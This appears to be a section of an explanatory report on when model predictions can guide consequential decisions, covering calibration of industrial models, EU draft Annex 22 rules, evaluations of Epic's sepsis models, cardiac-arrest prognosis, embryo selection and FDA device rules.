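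Suppose the safe limit is 0.40% carbon monoxide and the model predicts 0.30%. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance that the true level is above the limit is 16%. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the chance is 2.3%. A plant that considers a ruined catalyst 20 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention should intervene when the chance exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore intervene in the first case but not in the second, although the prediction is 0.30% in both. If the model is overconfident, the plant could fail to intervene when it should and ruin its catalyst.

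Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, propose a method called DiffUQ for getting the margin of error right without setting aside scarce laboratory measurements for recalibration. Like other Bayesian methods, it makes predictions with many versions of a model, each consistent with past data, and combines them. What is new for industrial models is how it finds the versions:

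1. Every set of model weights starts at zero and takes a series of small random steps.
2. A second neural network steers each step. Its training penalises strong steering and final weights that fit the data badly.
3. The developers collect the final weights from, say, 64 such paths.
4. The 64 resulting models each predict an outcome and its noise, and the method averages their probability distributions.

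Ma and colleagues tested DiffUQ on two industrial tasks. The first was to estimate the concentration of phenylacetic acid in a simulated 100,000-litre penicillin fermenter from the way the liquid scatters laser light. They trained the model on 60 batches and tested it on 30 others. The second was to estimate carbon monoxide from 26 other measurements at a real ammonia plant. They trained the model on the first 80% of the records and tested it on the last 20%.

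They compared the share of true values that should fall inside each interval with the share that did. If 90% intervals contain 84% of the true values, the gap is 6 percentage points. The table shows the average and largest gaps over many interval levels, in percentage points. Each Bayesian method except the single model used 64 versions, as did the ensemble at the ammonia plant.

| Method | Penicillin, average | Penicillin, largest | Ammonia, average | Ammonia, largest |
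|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffUQ | 4.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 4.9 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.5 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 11.1 | 20.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Single best-fitting model | 13.3 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.2 | 25.4 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 20.4 | 36.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

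(Mean-field inference treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent. The Stein method moves a group of models towards a good fit while keeping them apart, and the Langevin method adds noise to training and saves models along the way.)

DiffUQ also made the most accurate predictions on both tasks, though by small margins. It explained 95.7% of the variation in carbon monoxide, compared with 95.2% for the next best method. With only four versions of each model, the Stein method's intervals were better calibrated than DiffUQ's, with an average gap of 0.6 points compared with 0.9. Its predictions were less accurate, however.

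The ranking of the other methods changed a lot between the tasks, so a plant can't choose one from somebody else's results. Every method except mean-field inference had larger average gaps on the penicillin data. One reason may be that operators or fixed settings controlled the training batches, while an automatic controller ran the test batches. The laboratory values were also too infrequent to match every light reading, so the researchers used smooth curves to estimate the "true" values in between.

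Ma and colleagues chose to compare the methods without recalibration. That is fair for a plant with no measurements to spare, but a plant with 200 spare measurements could recalibrate an ensemble or use conformal prediction, and DiffUQ might then have no advantage. The gaps are also averages over all test cases, so carbon monoxide intervals could be right on average and still be too narrow at the high levels that damage the catalyst.

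Predictions of remaining life are also hard to check, because nobody learns when a part replaced early would have failed. Lawal and colleagues could run jet engines to failure in their tests because the engines were simulated.

### Results from working factories

The etching and ammonia studies used real production data, but neither reports what happened when somebody acted on a prediction. The penicillin data came from a simulator, and the 36 months of gas-sensor data that showed how models decay came from a test rig. There seem to be few published figures on how many good products a factory scrapped, or how many bad ones it released, because of a model.

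Commercial secrecy is probably one reason there is little published evidence. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), a study of small production datasets, withholds the actual machine settings, which it describes as a common convention. It also notes that many studies discard wafers with missing readings. A factory still has to decide what to do with those wafers, and the fault that caused a missing reading may also have spoiled the wafer. Accuracy measured only on complete records could therefore overstate accuracy in production. A factory that wants to let a model scrap products will mostly have to produce its own evidence through random audits.

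### Releasing a batch of medicine

In the EU, a manufacturer can't release a batch of medicine on a model's prediction alone, because a Qualified Person, an expert with legally defined duties, must certify the batch first. A model can supply evidence, but the Qualified Person is answerable for the decision. For veterinary medicines, a new, directly applicable regulation has covered certification and batch release since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. Patients may take part of a bad batch before the manufacturer recalls it, and destroying a good batch can leave patients without a scarce drug.

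The EU's planned rules for such models are in Annex 22 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until Annex 22 is final, AI falls under the general rules for computerised systems in Annex 11, which was last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

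PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it accepts only models that are static (they don't change during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). Under the draft, generative AI, including language models, should not be used for them. When generative AI is used for other purposes, qualified staff must make sure its output is suitable.

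A model that outputs a probability is still deterministic if it always gives the same batch the same probability, such as a 20% chance of being bad. Monte Carlo dropout makes new random choices for each prediction, so it would not be deterministic unless the developers fixed those choices in advance. They could make DiffUQ deterministic by saving its 64 sets of weights. A moving-window model that updated itself, as virtual metrology models may need to, would not be static, so the manufacturer would have to freeze each version and decide whether to retest it.

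These restrictions make a model easier to test, but they don't make it accurate, since a deterministic model can repeat the same mistake on every batch. Many commenters on the draft wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing. EMA held a workshop in June and July 2026 on safeguards that might allow adaptive and generative models. The final text may therefore be less strict, although one question in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* is whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

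#### Test data

Under the draft, the test data must represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations and subgroups such as types of defect. Verifying the labels may require several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. Developers must not have seen the test data, and the manufacturer must record when and how often it uses them. An object photographed for training should not normally appear in the final test, which prevents the mistake of testing a model on the same bearings used to train it.

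Each subgroup must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft sets no number. By the rule of three, a model must catch about 300 examples of a defect type without a miss to show that it misses less than 1% of them. Ten types would require 3,000 defective vials. If one vial in 1,000 were defective, the manufacturer would have to search about 3 million vials to find them, and more if some types were rarer than others.

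The draft also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure its human inspectors first. The model may be better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of defective vials and reject 1% of good ones, while a model catches 95% and rejects 2%. In a million vials with 1,000 defective ones, the model catches 50 more defects and rejects 9,990 more good vials. The model is better only if a missed defect is at least 200 times as bad as a wasted vial, and the manufacturer should make that judgement before the test.

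#### Confidence scores and human review

During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model abstain by returning "undecided". The draft doesn't require anyone to check that the scores are calibrated, so a model that was wrong half the time at 99% confidence could satisfy this clause, though it would probably fail the accuracy tests unless such cases were rare. The manufacturer must separately monitor whether new inputs are still within the range it tested the model on.

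Manufacturers may test a model less thoroughly if its output only informs a person's decision, but they then have to define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance and keep records of the reviews. For some uses, a person may have to review every output. Relying on reviewers is risky because they often accept wrong predictions, so the monitoring has to measure how many errors they catch.

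Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a manufacturer whose reviewers missed an error that affected a whole site. Its AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures), and the quality team approved each rating. The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site where those words were missing, it rated every deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high.

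Each classification looked plausible, and nobody noticed the error until someone compared several months of results by site. Counting high-risk deviations could have revealed it sooner. If one deviation in ten is normally high-risk, the chance of seeing none in 50 is about 0.5%. The manufacturer now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

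## When can a prediction guide medical treatment that cannot be undone?

Hospitals have published more than factories about predictions in daily use, much of it about sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Software recalculates each patient's risk, often every 15 minutes, and alerts a nurse or doctor when it passes a threshold. Staff then examine the patient and may order blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

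Most treatment that follows a sepsis alert is reversible. A doctor can stop the antibiotics after a day or two if tests find no infection, although a single dose occasionally causes a dangerous allergic reaction. Missing sepsis is more likely to do permanent harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A hospital can therefore accept many false alarms from a sepsis model, but not from a model that helps doctors decide whether to withdraw life support.

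### Epic's two sepsis models

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released in 2018. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and only about one in 38 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

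The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which is a form of leakage.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. For each system, the researchers chose a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

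| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Comparing these AUROCs directly with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading, because the two studies had different patients and defined sepsis differently. The 2026 study also ran the first model on the same patients as the second. The first model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, so the second model was better at all four systems, but by less than the 2021 figures suggest.

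The scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, and the same score means different things at different hospitals. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital therefore has to choose its threshold from its own data, even if the vendor has already adjusted the model to the hospital's patients.

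MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's sepsis rate, and with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 50%.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

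Wong and colleagues tested whether the model could find sepsis before doctors did by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order. But their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out cases that nobody treated. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would have made the alerts more likely to be counted as correct, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the model came into use.

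### Why the same model can score 0.86 and 0.62

A patient who stays for a day receives nearly 100 scores. Researchers can judge the model once per stay, by checking whether it raised an alarm before sepsis began, or once per score, by checking whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as four hours.

Suppose one patient never develops sepsis but has a score above the threshold for five hours. The stay counts as one false alarm, but the 20 scores from those hours count as 20 false predictions. Another patient's score rises above the threshold 12 hours before sepsis begins and stays there. That stay counts as one success, but only the 16 scores from the last four hours count as correct predictions, and the 32 earlier ones count as false. For these two patients together, the PPV is 50% per stay and 24% per prediction.

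In the 2026 study, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4% when the researchers counted each prediction and looked four hours ahead. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within those four hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it by the end of the stay.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026, preprint) found an even larger gap in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second Epic model ran as a silent trial on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals had not adjusted it to their own patients. The AUROC fell from 0.86 when measured per stay to 0.62 when measured per prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

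Counting by stay favoured the model in two ways. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so their earlier false alarms were not counted. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The median stay with sepsis lasted nearly seven days. The figure of 0.62 instead averages separate comparisons, each between patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours.

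Hospitals often silence the alerts for a while after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms led to the silencing of later, correct alerts in patients who went on to develop sepsis. A hospital should therefore test the model with the silencing in place.

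The hospital should count stays if staff respond to an alert by adding the patient to a watch list, which happens once per stay, and count alerts if every alert interrupts a nurse. At a PPV of 13%, checking a flagged patient is worthwhile if leaving a case unchecked is at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary check. At 4%, it must be at least 24 times as bad. Both PPVs may be reasonable for a quick look at a patient, but both are far too low for an irreversible treatment.

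### Do patients survive more often?

An accurate model helps no one if staff ignore it or would have acted just as quickly without it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care and found only three that measured the effects on treatment or patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight models and found that most of the evidence was retrospective and that researchers seldom reported calibration.

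Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The system had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Prompt confirmation of alerts was not randomly assigned. On a busy night, a doctor may be slow to confirm an alert and also slow to order a scan or notice a falling blood pressure. Patients would then do worse after a late confirmation even if the alert made no difference. The adjustment removes this bias only to the extent that the records show how busy the ward was and how ill each patient looked.

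*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared mortality before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER, the sepsis model that makes no prediction for unfamiliar patients. The model alerted nurses, who said in more than half of cases that they would notify a doctor immediately. In the next five months, 9.5% of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers estimated from earlier trends that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths.

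But mortality before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so it actually fell by only 0.8 percentage points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen, and the study had no concurrent group of similar patients without COMPOSER to test that forecast. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

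There is less evidence from randomised trials. A trial in Thailand assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert, and 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Boussina and colleagues mention two small trials. In one, with 142 patients, fewer died when staff used a sepsis model. In the other, at a single centre, patients whose doctors had Epic's first model spent more days alive and out of hospital. These results are encouraging, but we would need larger trials at several hospitals to show how many lives such alerts save.

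### What happens when a sepsis model abstains?

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how COMPOSER determines when to withhold a prediction. It uses conformal prediction to compare each patient's data with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the data don't resemble either collection closely enough, perhaps because many measurements are missing, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk estimate.

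Across more than 6 million sets of readings, COMPOSER abstained on about 20% of those from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. In intensive care at a hospital whose data had not been used to train it, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The proportion of alarms that were correct (the PPV) was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network, so about three in four alarms were false with either model.

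COMPOSER typically rejected every relevant reading for only about 1% of patients with sepsis, so abstention rarely hid such a patient completely. Shashikumar and colleagues leave open what staff should do with an indeterminate result, but suggest ordering the missing laboratory tests as one possibility. The abstention would then usefully delay the decision until more data arrived. If staff instead treat "indeterminate" as "low risk", they could miss the patients whose risk the model is least able to predict.

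### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

When a patient's heart stops, the brain may go without oxygen for several minutes. Many resuscitated patients remain unconscious, and after a few days the doctors and family may have to decide whether to continue life support. A false positive here is a prediction of a poor outcome for a patient who could have recovered.

The 2021 guidelines of the European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine protect such patients in three ways. First, doctors wait at least 72 hours and rule out other explanations for the coma, especially lingering sedatives. Second, they look for at least two signs of severe brain injury:

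- no reaction of the pupils or corneas
- no response in the brain's outer layer, on either side, to electrical pulses at the wrists
- a highly abnormal electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity
- a high blood level of an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release
- early, continuous muscle jerks
- widespread damage on a brain scan

Third, the guidelines favour tests whose false-positive rates were close to zero in published studies. If a patient has fewer than two of the signs, doctors hold the decision, continue to observe the patient and repeat the examination later.

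Like the water tank's two sensors, two tests help most when they fail for different reasons. If each test wrongly indicates a poor outcome in 2% of patients who could recover, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 in 2,500 of these patients. If lingering sedatives mislead both tests in 1% of these patients, that rises to about 1 in 100. Waiting 72 hours gives the sedatives time to clear, which makes the second test more valuable.

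Recent trials of treatments after cardiac arrest add a blinded assessor. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in the STEPCARE trial, which plans to include 3,500 patients and compares ways of managing sedation, fever and blood pressure. At 72 hours, an experienced physician who does not know which treatments a patient received assesses everyone in intensive care who is not yet awake and obeying commands. The physician states a prognosis but gives no advice on withdrawing life support.

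Before that assessment, doctors in the trial may not withdraw life support just because they expect a poor recovery. They may withdraw it if they discover an earlier refusal of such care or an advanced disease that rules it out, or if several organs have failed irreversibly.

Blinding the assessor to the treatment makes the comparison between treatments fairer. The trial aims to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 54.4%, or about 98 fewer deaths in a group of 1,750. Doctors who distrusted one treatment could create or hide a difference of that size if they withdrew life support earlier from the patients who received it. But blinding doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling prediction, because the assessor still sees the test results and a poor prognosis may still lead to withdrawal. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers would have to keep its result from the doctors who decide about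 life support.

### Does machine-learning prognosis meet that standard?

Teams in a 2023 international competition used the EEGs and basic records of 1,020 patients at seven hospitals to predict recovery from coma after cardiac arrest. The winning model identified the most patients with a poor outcome while wrongly predicting a poor outcome for no more than 5% of patients with a good one (Reyna, Amorim and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest*).

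That is a sensible way to compare models but a very weak standard for ending treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients are still unconscious, 300 of them could recover well, and a model correctly predicts a poor outcome for half of the other 700. The table shows the results at different false-positive rates. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many patients with good outcomes, and no false positives among them, a study would need to support each rate.

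| False-positive rate | Patients wrongly given a poor prognosis | PPV | Good outcomes needed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 95.9% | 60 |
| 1% | 3 | 99.2% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 99.9% | 3,000 |

A PPV of 95.9% would mean withdrawing life support from 15 people who could have recovered. Few studies of cardiac arrest include 300 patients with good outcomes, let alone 3,000, so even a perfect result would usually leave considerable doubt. The older tests have the same problem, which is one reason the guidelines recommend using more than one.

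The training data may also contain self-fulfilling predictions, because some of the patients died after doctors withdrew life support. A model that analyses the EEG is not necessarily an independent test if a specialist has already read the same EEG, because an effect of sedation could cause errors in both readings.

Machine-learning prognosis therefore doesn't yet meet the standard for deciding to withdraw treatment. It would be safer to use it to find patients with a good chance of recovery whom doctors might otherwise give up on. If such a prediction is wrong, the team can still withdraw treatment later.

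Even a perfect prognosis would not settle the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that any cut-off for calling a case hopeless, such as a 1% or 0.1% chance of recovery, is arbitrary, and that a patient may reasonably accept a small chance when the alternative is death. The patient usually cannot be asked, and relatives who speak for patients misjudge their wishes in a third to a half of cases. Doctors can therefore be less sure of what the patient wanted than of the prognosis.

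One possible remedy discussed in the review is a model trained on a patient's own writings and records to predict what treatment the patient would want. It remains hypothetical, and a hospital would have to check it against the choices of people who can still speak for themselves. But those choices may also change. In some research, only 70% of patients' recorded preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time.

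### Choosing an embryo

In fertility treatment, a clinic often has several embryos and transfers one. Embryologists usually choose by appearance, and several companies sell models that rank embryos from images. If the clinic freezes the others, it can try again after a poor choice, but the patient loses months, which may matter a great deal if she is nearly too old for treatment. If the clinic discards an embryo because of a low score, it cannot reverse the decision.

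*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one such model, iDAScore, in 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each patient had at least two suitable embryos. The model chose the embryo for half the patients, and embryologists chose for the other half. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the model and 48.2% with the embryologists.

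The researchers designed the trial to show that the model was at most 5 percentage points worse. The estimated difference was −1.7 points, but the 95% interval ran from −7.7 to +4.3, so they could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points. If the two methods were equal, a trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group, three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large.

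The model took about a tenth of the time. A clinic that freezes all usable embryos might accept the model for that reason, because it would affect only the order in which the clinic uses them. The trial does not support discarding embryos with low scores. It compared ways of choosing the first embryo to transfer, and it could not show whether an embryo the clinic did not transfer would have led to a pregnancy.

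### Deciding who needs hormone therapy with radiotherapy

Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer may also receive drugs that block testosterone. The drugs make the cancer less likely to spread but can cause tiredness, bone loss and sexual problems. Most of these effects fade when treatment ends, but cancer that has spread is rarely curable, so the mistake that cannot be undone is withholding the drugs from a man who needed them.

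In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on biopsy images to identify the men who would benefit from hormone therapy. They tested it on 1,594 men from an older trial that had randomly assigned radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. The model predicted a benefit for 34% of the men. Hormone therapy reduced the rate at which cancer spread in that group by 66%, compared with 8% among the other men, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

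This is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone. Because the drugs were assigned at random, the researchers could compare about 15 years of outcomes between similar men who did and did not receive them. A model trained only on ordinary hospital records could have failed to distinguish men who did well because of the drugs from men who would have done well anyway.

The result still doesn't prove that the second group can safely go without the drugs. The 95% interval for the drugs' effect in those men ran from a 41% reduction in spread to a 43% increase, so some of them may benefit considerably. A doctor could reasonably use the result to discuss omitting the drugs with a man who fears the side effects, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a man who wants the lowest possible risk of spread.

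### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the law exempts it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision is exempt only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A model that analyses EEGs, embryo images or biopsy slides therefore cannot qualify. A sepsis score calculated from a patient's records may qualify, depending largely on whether a doctor can see and judge the reasons for an alert. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation.

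The evidence the FDA requires for software that counts as a medical device depends on the risk. Most moderate-risk devices need only be as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can go through a review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Shashikumar and colleagues note that the agency considers both false positives and false negatives when it weighs benefits against risks. In 2021 they knew of no machine-learning device for predicting sepsis that could legally be sold in the United States. The FDA authorised one, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo in April 2024.

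A company can often support its application for authorisation with a study of the software's accuracy, so authorisation does not generally mean that a trial has shown that patients live longer. A hospital still has to find out whether the software improves care and which threshold suits its own patients.

A company that changes an authorised model in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review. It can make planned changes without one if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan submitted with the original application. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

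Suppose a company wants to retrain a sepsis model every year on each hospital's own records. Under its plan, the company could keep the inputs the same, set aside recent patients' records for testing, and reject any new version that misses more cases than the old one. It would need a new review to use the model for children.

The testing protocol would be much harder to write for a model that helped decide when to end life support, because each year's new records would have selective labels: they would not show whether patients taken off life support could have recovered. The company would need outcomes from patients who continued treatment despite a poor prediction, and the plan would have to state where those outcomes would come from.
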